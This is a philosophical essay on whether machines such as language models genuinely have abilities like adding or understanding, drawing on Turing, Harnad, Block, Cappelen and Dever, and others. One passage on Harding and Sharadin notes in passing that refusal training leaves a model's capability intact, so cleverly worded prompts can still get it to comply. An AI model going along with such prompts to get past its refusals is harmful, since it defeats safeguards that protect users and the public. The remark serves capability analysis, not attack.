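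Turing replied in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise. He expected a critic to say that the surprise came from his own creative mental act, so the machine deserved no credit. The critic would have a point, since people can be surprised by the consequences of their own instructions. Turing made a stronger reply when he asked who could be certain that their own original work had not simply grown out of what they were taught.

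On the conditional analysis and on Jaster's account, it does not matter where an ability came from. Ana can multiply if she reliably succeeds when she tries, no matter who taught her. Ryle's distinction between drill and training also depends on whether a person can now adapt and correct mistakes, rather than on the person's history.

Credit matters more on Sosa and Greco's view, but why someone *has* a competence is still a different question from why they succeeded on a particular occasion. A good teacher may explain why Ana can multiply, but Ana's own competence explains why she wrote 99,242 for 347 × 286. Likewise, the calculator's designers made it able to multiply, but they did not work out that product. The player inside the Mechanical Turk, by contrast, chose its moves during the game.

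How much credit the people who wrote a model's training data deserve depends on what the model produces. If it reproduces a published proof word for word, most of the credit belongs to the proof's author, as it would if a student had recited the proof. If it solves a problem that nobody had solved before, none of those people supplied the solution, though many may have supplied methods that the model used. Most answers probably fall in between, with the credit shared, as it was between Ted and his teammate.

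Something may have a competence even if it doesn't deserve most of the credit for its success. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey (2007) objected to credit theories of knowledge with the case of a visitor to Chicago who asks a stranger for directions. The stranger deserves most of the credit for the visitor's true belief, but the visitor now knows the way. Credit can also mean praise for effort, and one can deny a calculator that praise while accepting that it can multiply.

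### Harding and Sharadin on what a model can do

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to systems such as language models, without taking a position on whether these are agents. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries", across a suitable range of questions. These conditions include the wording of the request and the method of choosing each token from the model's probabilities.

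In this account, "trying" has a technical sense. A model tries to add two numbers if the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at adding them. Trying in this sense does not require effort or a conscious intention, and a model can try to add and get the sum wrong.

Harding and Sharadin introduce this condition to rule out coincidences. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. We can check this by changing the question. If the model were adding, changing 23 to 24 would change its output, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" would not. A model that is only following the instruction will output 57 every time.

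To evaluate a model, a researcher gives it many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that do not count as attempts, and calculates how often the rest are correct. The best conditions may differ between models, because a wording that helps one may hinder another. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts the same definition of a capability.

By this definition, Harding and Sharadin argue, training a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it less likely to try to fulfil them but leaves its ability to do so intact, which is why a cleverly worded prompt can still get it to comply. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) draws a related distinction between a capability, which predicts success across tasks, and a propensity, which is a systematic tendency to behave in a certain way. A perfect filter on a model's outputs would mask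 the model's ability to produce hate speech, although the model and filter together would lack that ability.

One objection to the account is that an evaluator could improve a model's score by dismissing its failures as cases where it did not try. To guard against this, Harding and Sharadin want evaluators to choose the test for trying in advance, and to be cautious when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. Another objection is that the test is hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, for example, almost any change to the original text may require a change in the output, so there may be no irrelevant changes to use as a check.

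Lehrer's sweets raise another problem. Suppose training ensured that no prompt could ever get a model to try to produce hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed *if* it tried, but it seems wrong to say that it can produce such speech. Harding and Sharadin suggest also requiring that some action be practically available to the model. Whether an action is available depends on how likely the model is to produce text that counts as performing it.

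They also accept that their behavioural test cannot distinguish two capacities that produce the same behaviour in all conditions. They suggest that "genuine" understanding and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be two such capacities. Researchers might then have to examine the model's internal workings to tell them apart. But Searle would not accept even a complete account of a program's workings as evidence of understanding, so the definition cannot settle his dispute with his critics.

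### Mistakes, human methods and consciousness

Of these accounts, only the simple conditional analysis implies that a single failure can disprove an ability, and the missed putt is a good reason to reject that analysis. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, use "performance–existence fallacy" for the mistake of treating poor performance as evidence that a system lacks linguistic or cognitive capacities. Young children make many mistakes and give irrelevant answers, yet nobody doubts that they have minds. But repeated failure at a particular task in good conditions is evidence that someone cannot do it reliably.

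None of the accounts requires a machine to do a task the way a human does. Jaster's account is about how often someone succeeds. Ryle, Sosa and Greco care how the success comes about, but an unfamiliar method can be flexible, and it can explain a success as well as a familiar one can. Millière and Rathkopf argue that a model with a general method for addition could be competent at it even if people add differently.

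The accounts don't state that consciousness is necessary, either. Ryle thought that an intelligent performer pays attention, but he denied that paying attention was a second, hidden process, and he thought that sums done on paper exercised the mind as much as sums done in the head. Consciousness might still be necessary if nobody can try or intend to do something without it. In that case Harding and Sharadin's "trying" would not be real trying, and a model would lack any ability that requires real trying. A denier could also argue that a particular ability involves conscious experience, which is plausible for enjoying a piece of music but much less so for multiplying 347 by 286.

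## Applying the same denial to humans

Any reason for denying that a machine has an ability can be tested by applying it to people. If it implies that people lack an ability they plainly have, the reason is flawed.

A chatbot correctly explains why most coasts have two high tides a day, but a critic says that it does not understand the tides because it only repeats what it was taught. Ana can also explain the tides, and she only repeats what a teacher taught her at school. If the critic's reason is good, Ana does not understand the tides either.

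This is a *parity argument*. Let A be the ability, and let P be whatever the critic thinks the machine lacks.

1. If lacking P means lacking A, then whoever lacks P lacks A.
2. Some humans lack P and have A.
3. Therefore P is not necessary for A.

Here A stands for understanding the tides, and P stands for having worked out some of the explanation for oneself. The argument is valid, since one exception refutes a claim about everybody. But it does not show that the chatbot understands the tides, because the chatbot may lack something else that understanding requires.

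The second premise is usually the one to check, because the people in the example must lack exactly what the machine lacks. The criticism "it only repeats what it was taught" is ambiguous. It may mean that the chatbot can only recite. Ana is not a counterexample to that criticism, because she can also say what the tides would be like if the Earth had two moons. A pupil who could only recite the explanation would not understand it. On this reading, the critic's condition is correct for people, and the question is whether the chatbot can only recite.

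The critic may instead mean that the chatbot got the whole explanation from others. On this reading the parity argument succeeds, because Ana did too. Or the critic may mean that the chatbot has learnt everything from text, whereas Ana had seen water rise and fall before anyone explained the tides to her. No human has learnt everything from text, so there is no human counterexample, and the parity argument does not apply. A defender of the chatbot would need another reason to think that understanding the tides does not require experience of the world.

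### Turing's replies to his critics

Turing gave a version of this argument in his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*. He considered the objection that any intelligence in a machine only reflects its creator's. Turing thought this was rather like crediting a teacher with a pupil's discoveries. The teacher would be pleased that the teaching had worked, but would not claim the results "unless he had actually communicated them to his pupil". That exception covers a pupil who only recites what the teacher said.

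In the paper that introduced his conversational test, Turing (1950) replied to Jefferson's demand for a sonnet that came from thoughts and feelings. On the most extreme version of Jefferson's view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same rule, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Two people would then each believe that they think and the other does not. Turing wrote that people usually avoid this dispute by adopting "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

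Turing expected Jefferson to prefer a test to this sort of scepticism, and imagined an examiner questioning the machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks why it wrote "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine answers that "a spring day" would not scan. The examiner points out that "a winter's day" would, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call answers like these "an easy contrivance", a phrase he took to mean something like playing back a recording.

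Turing's reply works against a critic who demands certainty about machines but not about people, but it does not refute Jefferson's claim that a thinker must have feelings. Jefferson could hold that thinking requires feelings and that we have good, though inconclusive, reasons to believe other people have them. He could then reject Turing's test without doubting that other people think.

Turing also discussed what he called arguments from various disabilities, in which people grant that machines can do everything mentioned so far but insist that no machine will ever do X. His examples of X include being kind, falling in love, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new. He noted that people usually offer no support for such claims. He suspected that they were generalising from the thousands of machines they had seen, each useful for only one narrow purpose, much as English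 children may decide that everybody speaks English.

A parity argument works against some items on the list if the critic treats them as requirements for thinking. Someone who has lost the sense of taste cannot enjoy strawberries and cream, but can think as well as before. Turing makes a parity argument against the demand for something really new when he remarks that people's original work may have grown from what they were taught.

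Turing replied in a similar way to a mathematical objection. Logicians had proved that any machine of a certain kind will answer some questions wrongly or not at all, and some people concluded that the human mind was superior. Turing's short answer was that nobody had proved the human mind to be free of such limits. This reply is weaker than a parity argument because Turing did not produce a human who lacks P, but only pointed out that nobody had shown that humans have it.

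### The lifelong pen pal

The example of the pen pal one has never met comes from Harnad's *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992). Harnad requires the machine to be indistinguishable from a human correspondent for a lifetime, and he argues against treating Turing's test as a party game in which a program tries to fool judges for five minutes. His principle is that evidence good enough to convince us that a person has a mind must also be good enough for a machine.

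Harnad's principle goes further than the parity argument about Ana, which removes one reason for denying that the chatbot understands. The principle gives a positive reason to think a machine has a mind, based on the evidence we accept from people.

Harnad thought that letters were too narrow a test, since people can do much more than write. A computer pen pal could not tell you the colour of a flower you had enclosed with its birthday letter. He therefore proposed a Total Turing Test, which a machine would pass only if it could also do everything people do with their bodies. But a blind person could not see the flower's colour either, and nobody would doubt that they had a mind. Harnad can reply that he did not claim sight is necessary for having a mind. He wanted the machine to match human abilities as a whole, and a blind person can still touch and smell the flower.

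### The Anti-Discrimination Response

Cappelen and Dever turn the parity argument into a general policy for what they call the Game of Lacks, in which a critic claims that a language model cannot have some feature because it lacks something necessary for it. One reply is that the missing thing is not necessary, and the best way to show this is to find someone who has the feature without it. In their *Anti-Discrimination Response*, they tell critics to consider, before objecting to the mental life of a language model, whether the objection also threatens the mental lives of ordinary humans. Any condition on thought or language must be compatible with the whole range of human capacities and ways of life. If even one person can make assertions without meeting some condition, we should be very sceptical that assertion requires it.

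The AI researcher Murray Shanahan warned that chatbots do not share the "form of life" that underlies mutual understanding and trust among humans. Cappelen and Dever respond by applying the same standard to humans. They doubt that all humans share one form of life, because some people cannot live as the majority do, or choose not to, and can still think and speak.

This argument is too quick. A hermit may avoid other people and trust nobody, but somebody fed the hermit as a baby and taught the hermit to talk. Shanahan could say that this is enough of a shared form of life, and that a chatbot has had none of it. A person who has only some of a thing doesn't disprove the claim that people need at least some of it. It would be the same mistake to cite Ana's lesson on the tides as proof that someone who learned everything from text could understand the tides.

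Cappelen and Dever make a stronger case with animals. Bender and Koller wrote that learning a language relies on being aware of what another human is attending to and guessing what they intend to communicate. Taken literally, this would rule out communication between dolphins. Cappelen and Dever point out that even if we replace "human" with "language user", it is not obvious that every animal with some language can guess at intentions. The strength of this example depends on whether any animals have language in the relevant sense, which Cappelen and Dever suppose for the sake of argument.

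### Three ways out for the denier

Suppose someone has said that the chatbot cannot understand the tides because it got the explanation from others. If they are then told about Ana, they have three options.

The denier can consistently accept that Ana does not understand the tides. John Locke took a similar view in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), where he wrote that other people's opinions floating in our brains make us "not one jot the more knowing", even when they are true. But few people have checked for themselves that the Earth goes round the Sun, or when they were born. If people who haven't checked these things don't know them, saying that the chatbot doesn't know them either no longer distinguishes it from those people. Cappelen and Dever say they are open in principle to concluding that humans lack minds too. They would be content to show that the case for minds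 in language models is no worse than the case for human minds.

The denier can also drop the condition. The chatbot may still not understand the tides, but the denier would then need another reason to think so.

Finally, the denier can name a difference between Ana and the chatbot that matters to understanding. Remembering who taught her fails for the same reason as the old condition, since most people have forgotten who first told them about the tides. A more promising suggestion is that Ana would notice if an explanation contradicted what she had learnt. This plausibly matters, because someone who accepted both explanations would not have grasped either. But the chatbot might be able to do this too, and anyone can test whether it can.

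### Requirements and evidence

A machine's lack of some feature can be evidence that it lacks an ability, even if the ability doesn't require that feature. A *constitutive condition* is something a system must have in order to have the ability. An *evidential condition* is something whose absence makes it less likely that the system has the ability. Being unmarried is a constitutive condition of being a bachelor. Smoke is an evidential condition of fire, because most fires produce smoke but some do not.

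One exception refutes a constitutive condition, but it leaves an evidential one almost untouched. Suppose an examiner has found that 90 in every 100 pupils who understand the tides can answer the question about two moons, and so can 20 in every 100 who do not. (The numbers are invented.) A new pupil, who was as likely as not to understand the tides, gets the question wrong. The probability that the pupil understands them is now

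10 ÷ (10 + 80) ≈ 0.11

The probability was 0.5 before. Somebody objects that Ben understands the tides and got the question wrong because he was nervous. The examiner can agree, because the calculation already accounts for the ten in a hundred like Ben.

A critic of the chatbot can therefore withstand the parity argument by making a more modest claim. The critic can say, "It has never told us anything it wasn't taught, so it is probably reciting," and Ana's existence does not refute this. Grzankowski and colleagues describe arguments from a model's failures in this way, saying that a failure should lower our confidence that the model has the ability unless another explanation of the failure is equally good. But a critic who says "probably" must also accept evidence on the other side, such as a good answer about two moons. The critic cannot legitimately call something a requirement when denying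 the ability and then call it mere evidence when an exception turns up.

An evidential condition may also hold for people but not for machines. The examiner's figures came from pupils, and a machine might fail the question for reasons that would never affect a pupil. Anyone who uses the figures to judge a chatbot needs a reason to think they apply to machines too.

### What we know from our own case

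Deniers may object that we have better reason to think people understand things than to think machines do. I know from my own case that I understand things. Other people have bodies and brains like mine and grew up much as I did, so I can reasonably conclude that they understand things too. That inference is weaker for a chatbot, because it is much less like me.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept that we have more evidence when we meet a person face to face, but they argue that having skin or a circulatory system seems irrelevant, at least in principle, to having a mind. They think that if a correspondent we can't see seems rational and motivated, only chauvinism would lead us to start by denying that it has a mind.

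Brains give the denier a stronger argument than skin does, however, because they produce understanding in every case we are sure of. Harnad said that facts about biology play no role in his judgement about a human pen pal, but most people who receive letters assume that a human wrote them. If they learn that a machine did, they lose a reason to think the letters were produced in the usual way, so it is not arbitrary for them to become less confident that the writer understands.

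This still doesn't make a brain a requirement. Likeness to ourselves is evidence, and it matters most when we have little other evidence, as with feelings. It matters much less when we judge whether someone understands the tides, because we can ask them questions. An examiner would judge Ana's understanding by her answers, without looking at her brain, and if she answered badly, her likeness to the examiner would not make up for it.

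### What is normal for a kind

Another reply is that people who lack the feature are not counterexamples, because they belong to a kind that normally has it. A dog that has lost a leg still belongs to a four-legged species. Similarly, Ana may have worked out nothing about the tides, but humans generally work things out.

Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this reply when they answer Bender and Koller. Guessing at a speaker's intentions may well be necessary to learn a language as *normal humans* do. But nobody claims that language models are normal humans, so this would not show that the models cannot communicate in some other way.

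A more basic difficulty is that an individual does not get an ability by belonging to a kind whose members usually have it. A woman who never learnt to read cannot read, even though most humans can. If being human does not give her an ability she lacks, it is hard to see how it could give anyone a missing requirement for an ability.

Being human is still evidence of ability, so we may reasonably presume that a silent pupil can talk. It may also affect how we ought to treat someone. Many people think we owe a man in a coma respect as a human being whatever he can now do, but owing him respect does not imply that he can do arithmetic.

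The denier could reply instead that *somebody* must have worked out the tides, even if Ana did not, and that she understands them through a chain of teachers and books going back to Isaac Newton and others. This is reasonable for knowledge that people pass on. But the chatbot's training text also goes back to Newton, so the denier would have to explain why such a chain can give Ana understanding but not the chatbot.

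### Systems built to mimic

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) give a better reason for treating the two differently in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*. They argue that if aliens arrived in a spaceship and greeted us, we should assume by default that the aliens were conscious, but that we should not assume this about a robot designed to imitate people, even if it greeted us equally well.

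Their account of mimicry comes from biology. Viceroy butterflies look like monarchs, which are poisonous, so birds that have learnt to avoid monarchs avoid viceroys too. (The real case is more complicated, as Schwitzgebel and Pober note.) Mimicry involves a model (the monarch), a mimic (the viceroy) and a receiver (the bird). The model has a visible feature that goes with some further trait, as the monarch's colouring goes with poison. The mimic has a similar visible feature *because* of how the receiver reacts to it, not because the mimic has the further trait. A toy that says "hello" is a mimic in this sense, since it makes the sound because children take it for a greeting and has no intention of greeting anyone.

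The argument is that a mimic's visible features are not normally enough to show that it has the trait those features indicate in whatever it mimics. Many AI systems mimic the signs of consciousness, so we cannot infer that they are conscious from signs that would normally indicate consciousness in a human. Schwitzgebel and Pober do not conclude that such systems lack consciousness. A mimic may happen to have the trait, but showing this requires further argument.

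They accept that if an alien and a robot were alike in everything that matters for consciousness, both would be conscious or neither would. But they reject the principle that we should judge the two by the same tests, because a thing's history affects what its behaviour is evidence of. This is a good answer to Harnad. It would be arbitrary to ask for more evidence from a pen pal just because it is a machine, but it would not be arbitrary to ask for more because its makers trained it to write the sort of letters people write.

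Schwitzgebel and Pober also apply their argument about consciousness to knowledge. When a person writes that the capital of California is Sacramento, this is a reliable sign that the person knows it. When ChatGPT writes the same sentence, they argue, we cannot infer that it knows this, because it produces the sentence to match human text. If that text had been different, ChatGPT's answer would have been different, even with the world unchanged.

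The last point is equally true of many people. If all Ana's schoolbooks had named Los Angeles, she would say Los Angeles. Schwitzgebel and Pober would instead locate the difference in what explains her answer. They contrast mimicry with how children learn words, since a child who repeats a new word for an object usually does so because she has understood what it refers to. Even a parrot can do more than mimic. Alex, a grey parrot that the psychologist Irene Pepperberg studied for many years, said "four corner paper" in the presence of square pieces of paper.

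Some pupils are mimics and may learn to write "gravitational gradient" in an essay on the tides only because examiners take the phrase as a sign of understanding. Examiners who suspect this stop giving credit for the phrase and ask a harder question. The mimicry argument therefore applies to people as well as machines and gives sensible results for both.

Training on human explanations weakens some evidence of competence much more than other evidence. Suppose a pupil who understands the tides is 20 times as likely to explain them fluently as one who does not. A system trained on human explanations might explain them fluently whether or not it understands them, in which case the ratio would be close to 1 and fluency would be almost no evidence of understanding. The same applies to a confident tone, or to a phrase such as "Ah, I see my mistake".

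A butterfly can have a monarch's colours without its poison, because the two are separable. But a program cannot keep imitating a chess champion's wins against strong opponents without being good at chess. The same holds for correct answers to new and varied questions. If competence is the capacity to meet the standard of a task, then repeatedly meeting that standard in new cases is exercising competence, not just showing signs of it. The argument keeps its force only if understanding requires something beyond that capacity, such as conscious experience.

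Schwitzgebel and Pober make two concessions that support the same conclusion. First, after pretraining, developers may reward a model for correct answers, not merely humanlike ones, so the model is no longer a pure mimic. Second, the harder a receiver is to satisfy, the more a mimic may need the real trait. For example, the obvious way for a mimic to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one.

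### Whether the comparison demeans people

In 2021 Emily Bender and three colleagues called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that the models put together pieces of language by probability, without understanding. In December 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he and his readers were stochastic parrots too. Bender thinks such comparisons dehumanise people. In a 2023 profile in *New York* magazine, she said that people want so badly to believe language models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match what the models can do.

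Altman's joke is not a parity argument, because if humans and chatbots are both parrots, then humans do not understand what they say. That is the first of the denier's ways out, and an unattractive one. The parity argument needs the opposite premise, that Ana *does* understand the tides even though she learnt about them from a teacher.

Even so, Bender's charge would not refute Altman, because a claim can be both demeaning and true. The charge does give people a reason to ask for good evidence before accepting Altman's claim, given how badly people have treated those they regarded as mindless. But the same concern counts against careless denials of ability. Readers doubted, for example, that the enslaved poet Phillis Wheatley could have written her own poems. If a critic says that nobody can think without conversation or a shared way of life, the claim also covers any person who has neither,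 even if the critic didn't mean them.

Even when the comparison is kindly meant, a disabled person may reasonably resent being used mainly as a precedent for a chatbot. Defenders of machines can reduce the offence by saying exactly which condition they are testing and by not suggesting that a person's worth depends on the result. Ana and the chatbot could both understand the tides without mattering equally.

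## Denials based on how the machine works

Some critics object to how a machine produces its answers, whatever their quality. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called large language models "little more than autocomplete on steroids". Cal Newport wrote in the *New Yorker* that ChatGPT produces its answers through endless multiplication, and that it imitates rather than creates.

Cappelen and Dever quote both remarks as examples of what they call the *"just an X" fallacy*. The critic gives evidence that a language model is X, for example a program that continues text, and concludes that it is *just* X. This doesn't follow, because something can be X and other things too, as Michael Jordan was more than a basketball player.

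A critic might repair the argument by adding that X, such as text prediction, explains everything the machine does. Cappelen and Dever reply that if "everything the machine does" includes understanding questions, the critic has conceded the point, and if it doesn't, the critic has assumed what they were supposed to prove. But the critic can avoid both problems by describing the behaviour in terms that everyone accepts, such as "it produces text that readers take for a correct answer", and then arguing that text prediction explains this so well that we have no reason to suppose the machine understands anything. The critic still has to show that the explanation is good enough.

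People can also use "just" honestly. A doctor who says "It's just a cold" may have considered pneumonia and ruled it out. Newport likewise gave specific reasons when he wrote that ChatGPT had no model of its surroundings and no memory of past conversations. People can check such claims, but the claims can go out of date, as the one about memory did when OpenAI added that feature to ChatGPT.

In *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025) criticise what they call "Justaism", which is dismissing language models as "just" something simple without specifying which critical capacities they lack, or without supporting the claim that they lack them. This criticism does not apply to someone who does both, even if that person's conclusion is wrong.

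It is also unclear why a critic should stop at saying that a language model predicts tokens. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) points out that a stricter critic could say the model does not even do that, and only crunches numbers. But "it predicts tokens" is a true and useful description, because training rewards and penalises the model for its predictions. A critic who accepts that description for this reason needs some reason not to also accept "it adds" or "it answers questions".

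Millière and Buckner identify a related mistake, the *redescription fallacy*. Developers pretrain language models to predict tokens, and the fallacy is to infer that the models do nothing else and therefore cannot reason. This overlooks the later stages of training and confuses the goal that shaped a system with a complete description of what the system does.

In an example from Grzankowski and colleagues, predicting what comes after "2 + 2 =" is an arithmetic problem, and predicting what comes after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a logic problem. A model can predict the next token by solving the problem or by having seen the same line thousands of times. "It predicts the next token" is true in both cases, so we can't use that description to determine which method the model used.

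### Four kinds of debunking argument

Grzankowski and colleagues classify these arguments in two ways. The critic may appeal to how developers trained the model or to how the trained model works. And the critic may claim that this makes a mental explanation *superfluous*, so we need not mention beliefs or understanding, or that it *excludes* one, so beliefs or understanding cannot explain the behaviour. The table gives an example of each combination.

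| | Mental explanation superfluous | Mental explanation excluded |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | A chatbot reports feelings because it learnt from human descriptions of feelings. | A chatbot cannot understand language because it learnt from text, not by communicating with people. |
| **Mechanism** | A chatbot's assertions are successful predictions of tokens, so we need not suppose that it believes them. | A chatbot cannot feel pain because it only multiplies grids of numbers, and pain requires a body. |

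The "stochastic parrots" argument of Bender and her colleagues belongs in the top right. They wrote that a language model's text does not rest on any intention to communicate, or on any idea of the world or of what the reader is thinking. Their reason was that the training data "never included sharing thoughts with a listener". They added that the machine cannot share thoughts either. On this view, a system can come to produce coherent text in two ways, but it gains understanding only from a history of working out what other speakers mean.

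Calling a model a stochastic parrot is also a claim about its mechanism, namely that it puts language together "haphazardly" and without reference to meaning. That claim belongs in the bottom right of the table and needs separate evidence, because a system that learnt only from text might still use it less haphazardly. The claim also does not follow from the fact that a model predicts tokens. As *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* points out, a next-word predictor would be a stochastic parrot only if predicting words involved no sensitivity to meaning.

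One can dispute both the supposed requirement for understanding and the claim that machines fail to meet it. Grzankowski and colleagues add that adjusting chatbots to people's preferences may teach them to represent what people want. Bender and colleagues' remark about the training data does not rule this out.

### Neurons and natural selection

Grzankowski and colleagues propose two tests for arguments that a mental explanation is superfluous. The critic's explanation must compete with the mental one, so that accepting the critic's means rejecting the other. It must also be the better explanation.

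Suppose Ana is explaining the tides. A neuroscientist could in principle explain every movement of her lips by the activity of her nerve cells, without mentioning the Moon. Few people would conclude that she does not understand the tides, because the activity of her nerve cells may be how her understanding produces her words. A critic who thinks that multiplying grids of numbers rules out understanding must either say the same about neurons or explain the difference.

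Some philosophers worry that the two explanations compete even for people. If Ana's neurons are enough to move her lips, her understanding seems to play no part in moving them. This worry, if sound, applies to Ana as much as to the chatbot, and a defender of the chatbot may be able to use any answer that works for Ana.

Natural selection is the human counterpart of training. It favoured those of Ana's ancestors who left more descendants, and reasoning well probably helped them survive. The evolutionary explanation of her brain is therefore compatible with the claim that she reasons, and calling her brain just a device for leaving descendants would commit the redescription fallacy.

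However, some evolutionary explanations do compete with the claim that an ability is genuine. Many parents think their own baby is unusually beautiful. Suppose natural selection favoured this tendency because parents who had it took better care of their babies. Parents would then admire their babies whatever the babies looked like, so their admiration would be poor evidence of beauty. Similarly, a chatbot's report of its feelings is poor evidence that it has them, because training could produce the report either way. A long run of correct answers to new addition problems is better evidence of ability, because training could hardly produce them without giving the model a method that works for addition.

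As for the second test, simplicity is a reason to prefer one explanation over another only if the two are otherwise equally good. Critics usually prefer their explanation because it is simpler, but Grzankowski and colleagues argue that the two are not equally good. In the Sally–Anne test, used with young children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. The child must say where Sally will look. If a model answers "in the basket" because it can represent what people believe, we can expect it to handle other stories about mistaken beliefs. The explanation that it predicts the next token gives us no reason to expect this, and would have been just as true if the model had answered "in the box".

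Critics who argue from training are partly right, because facts about training support some predictions. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood is irrelevant to the task. They found that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51 per cent of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence, but 13 per cent of the time when it was improbable. Training had left GPT-4 with a bias, but it did not follow from the training that GPT-4 could not decode ciphers at all.

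To cast doubt on an ability, a critic needs a more specific account of how the machine gets its answers.

### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited a horse called Hans, who answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. A committee of experts found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and published his results in 1907. Hans was usually right when he could see a questioner who knew the answer, but hardly ever when the questioner did not know it or blinkers blocked his view. Pfungst noticed that questioners bent forward slightly to watch the hoof and, without meaning to, raised their heads a little when the taps reached the right number. Hans stopped tapping when he saw this movement.

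Pfungst's explanation passes both tests. It competes with the claim that Hans worked out the sums, because a movement of the questioner's head, not the sum, determined when he stopped tapping. It is also the better explanation, because it predicts when Hans would fail.

Pfungst also took the horse's part. He asked people to think of a number, tapped with his hand, and stopped when he saw them move. He was usually right, and he could also add. Learning how a performance was produced can therefore show that it is not evidence of an ability, without showing that the performer lacks the ability. The reason to think that Hans could not do arithmetic is that he failed without cues, even though von Osten had spent years teaching him.

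### A machine that looks up every reply

Hans's failures exposed him, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that would never fail a conversational test and would still have no intelligence. He used this example to argue against the view that intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might say. He defended *psychologism*, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it.

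Suppose the test lasts an hour. Programmers write down every possible conversation of that length in which the machine's side is sensible, and store them all. When the judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines so far, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but it only matches strings of letters. Block thought the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its replies came from the programmers.

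Block allowed that a machine could be intelligent without thinking as people do. He also imagined Martians who write for our journals and enjoy our films. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds work quite differently from ours, as though an engineer had designed them differently. One design might reason directly in English sentences, while another first translated them into a logical language. Block thought it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. His lookup machine and his Martians both differ from us internally, so anyone who judges intelligence by process has to specify which differences matter.

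In a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber called Block's argument the best one against behavioral tests of intelligence, but thought it failed because nobody could build the machine. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber 2014) calculates how long a conversation a machine could memorise. It estimates that English carries about 5 bits of information per word and that people speak about 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits per second. Each extra second of conversation therefore multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000.

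Shieber then imagined a store that filled the universe and held one bit in every *Planck volume*, a cube about 10⁻³⁵ metres across and far smaller than the nucleus of an atom. The longest test such a store could support is

log₂(bits stored) ÷ (bits per second) ≈ 610 ÷ 16.7 ≈ 37 seconds

Making the universe ten times as wide would raise the limit by just over half a second. Signals would take billions of years to cross a store that size, and when Shieber required the replies to arrive in time, the limit fell to about 27 seconds. At a more realistic density of a trillion bits per cubic centimetre, the limit for a store with a radius of one mile would be less than six seconds.

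Block had expected an objection of this kind, and replied that his machine only had to be conceivable. If intelligence *is* a capacity to converse sensibly, even an imaginary machine could not have the capacity without being intelligent. Shieber's calculation shows that a real machine that converses sensibly for an hour, on any subject the judge likes, is not looking up its replies in a complete table, but it does not refute Block's reply. Block's machine therefore gives us a reason to reject that definition of intelligence, but very little reason to doubt the intelligence of any machine we might meet.

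Millière and Buckner make the same point about language models. These models memorise some of their training text word for word, but they also produce text that is not in it, and they can memorise only so much. Shieber estimates that there are about 2⁷⁵ plausible fifteen-word passages, or roughly 40 billion trillion, which is too many for a language model with a trillion weights to store a separate reply to each.

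### The summation room

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque applied similar reasoning to a simpler task. He imagined a room containing a person who cannot add. People outside pass in lists of twenty ten-digit numbers, and the person has to pass back the sum of each list.

One way to do this is with Book A. The person turns to the chapter for the first number, the section for the second, the subsection for the third, and so on, and eventually finds the sum printed there. Levesque thinks it obvious that this person is not adding, any more than someone who phones a friend for the answer. But there are 10¹⁰ possibilities for each of the twenty numbers, so the book needs

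(10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries.

Even with Levesque's generous figure of 10¹⁰⁰ atoms in the universe, each atom would have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. A partial book would be useless, because even one with 10²⁰ entries would almost certainly not contain a randomly chosen list of numbers.

Book B is the size of a pamphlet. It has a table of 100 entries that gives the sum of any two single digits, and some instructions for using it. To add 7 to 058, for example, the person takes these steps:

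1. Look up 7 and 8, which gives 15. Write 5 and carry 1.
2. Look up 1 and 5, which gives 06. Write 6 to the left of the 5 and carry 0.
3. Look up 0 and 0, which gives 00. Write 0 to the left of the 6.

The result is 065. The person works down each column in this way, starting from the right, and carries what is left over to the next column. The person consults the little table 600 times to complete the sum. Levesque holds that anyone who memorises Book B has learnt to add, even if the book uses unfamiliar signs for the digits and the person never realises that the task is arithmetic.

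In Levesque's view, the important difference is that small changes to Book B would let it handle longer lists and longer numbers, while Book A would need a new entry for every new list. Having a table cannot be what disqualifies Book A, since both books contain one. The table's size cannot be the reason either. Levesque describes another book that handles two digits at a time with a 10,000-entry table, and a third that relies on a device storing the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Someone who uses the device repeatedly to work through a list is adding, only with very large "digits". But if the whole task were to add two ten-digit numbers, using the device once would just be looking up the answer.

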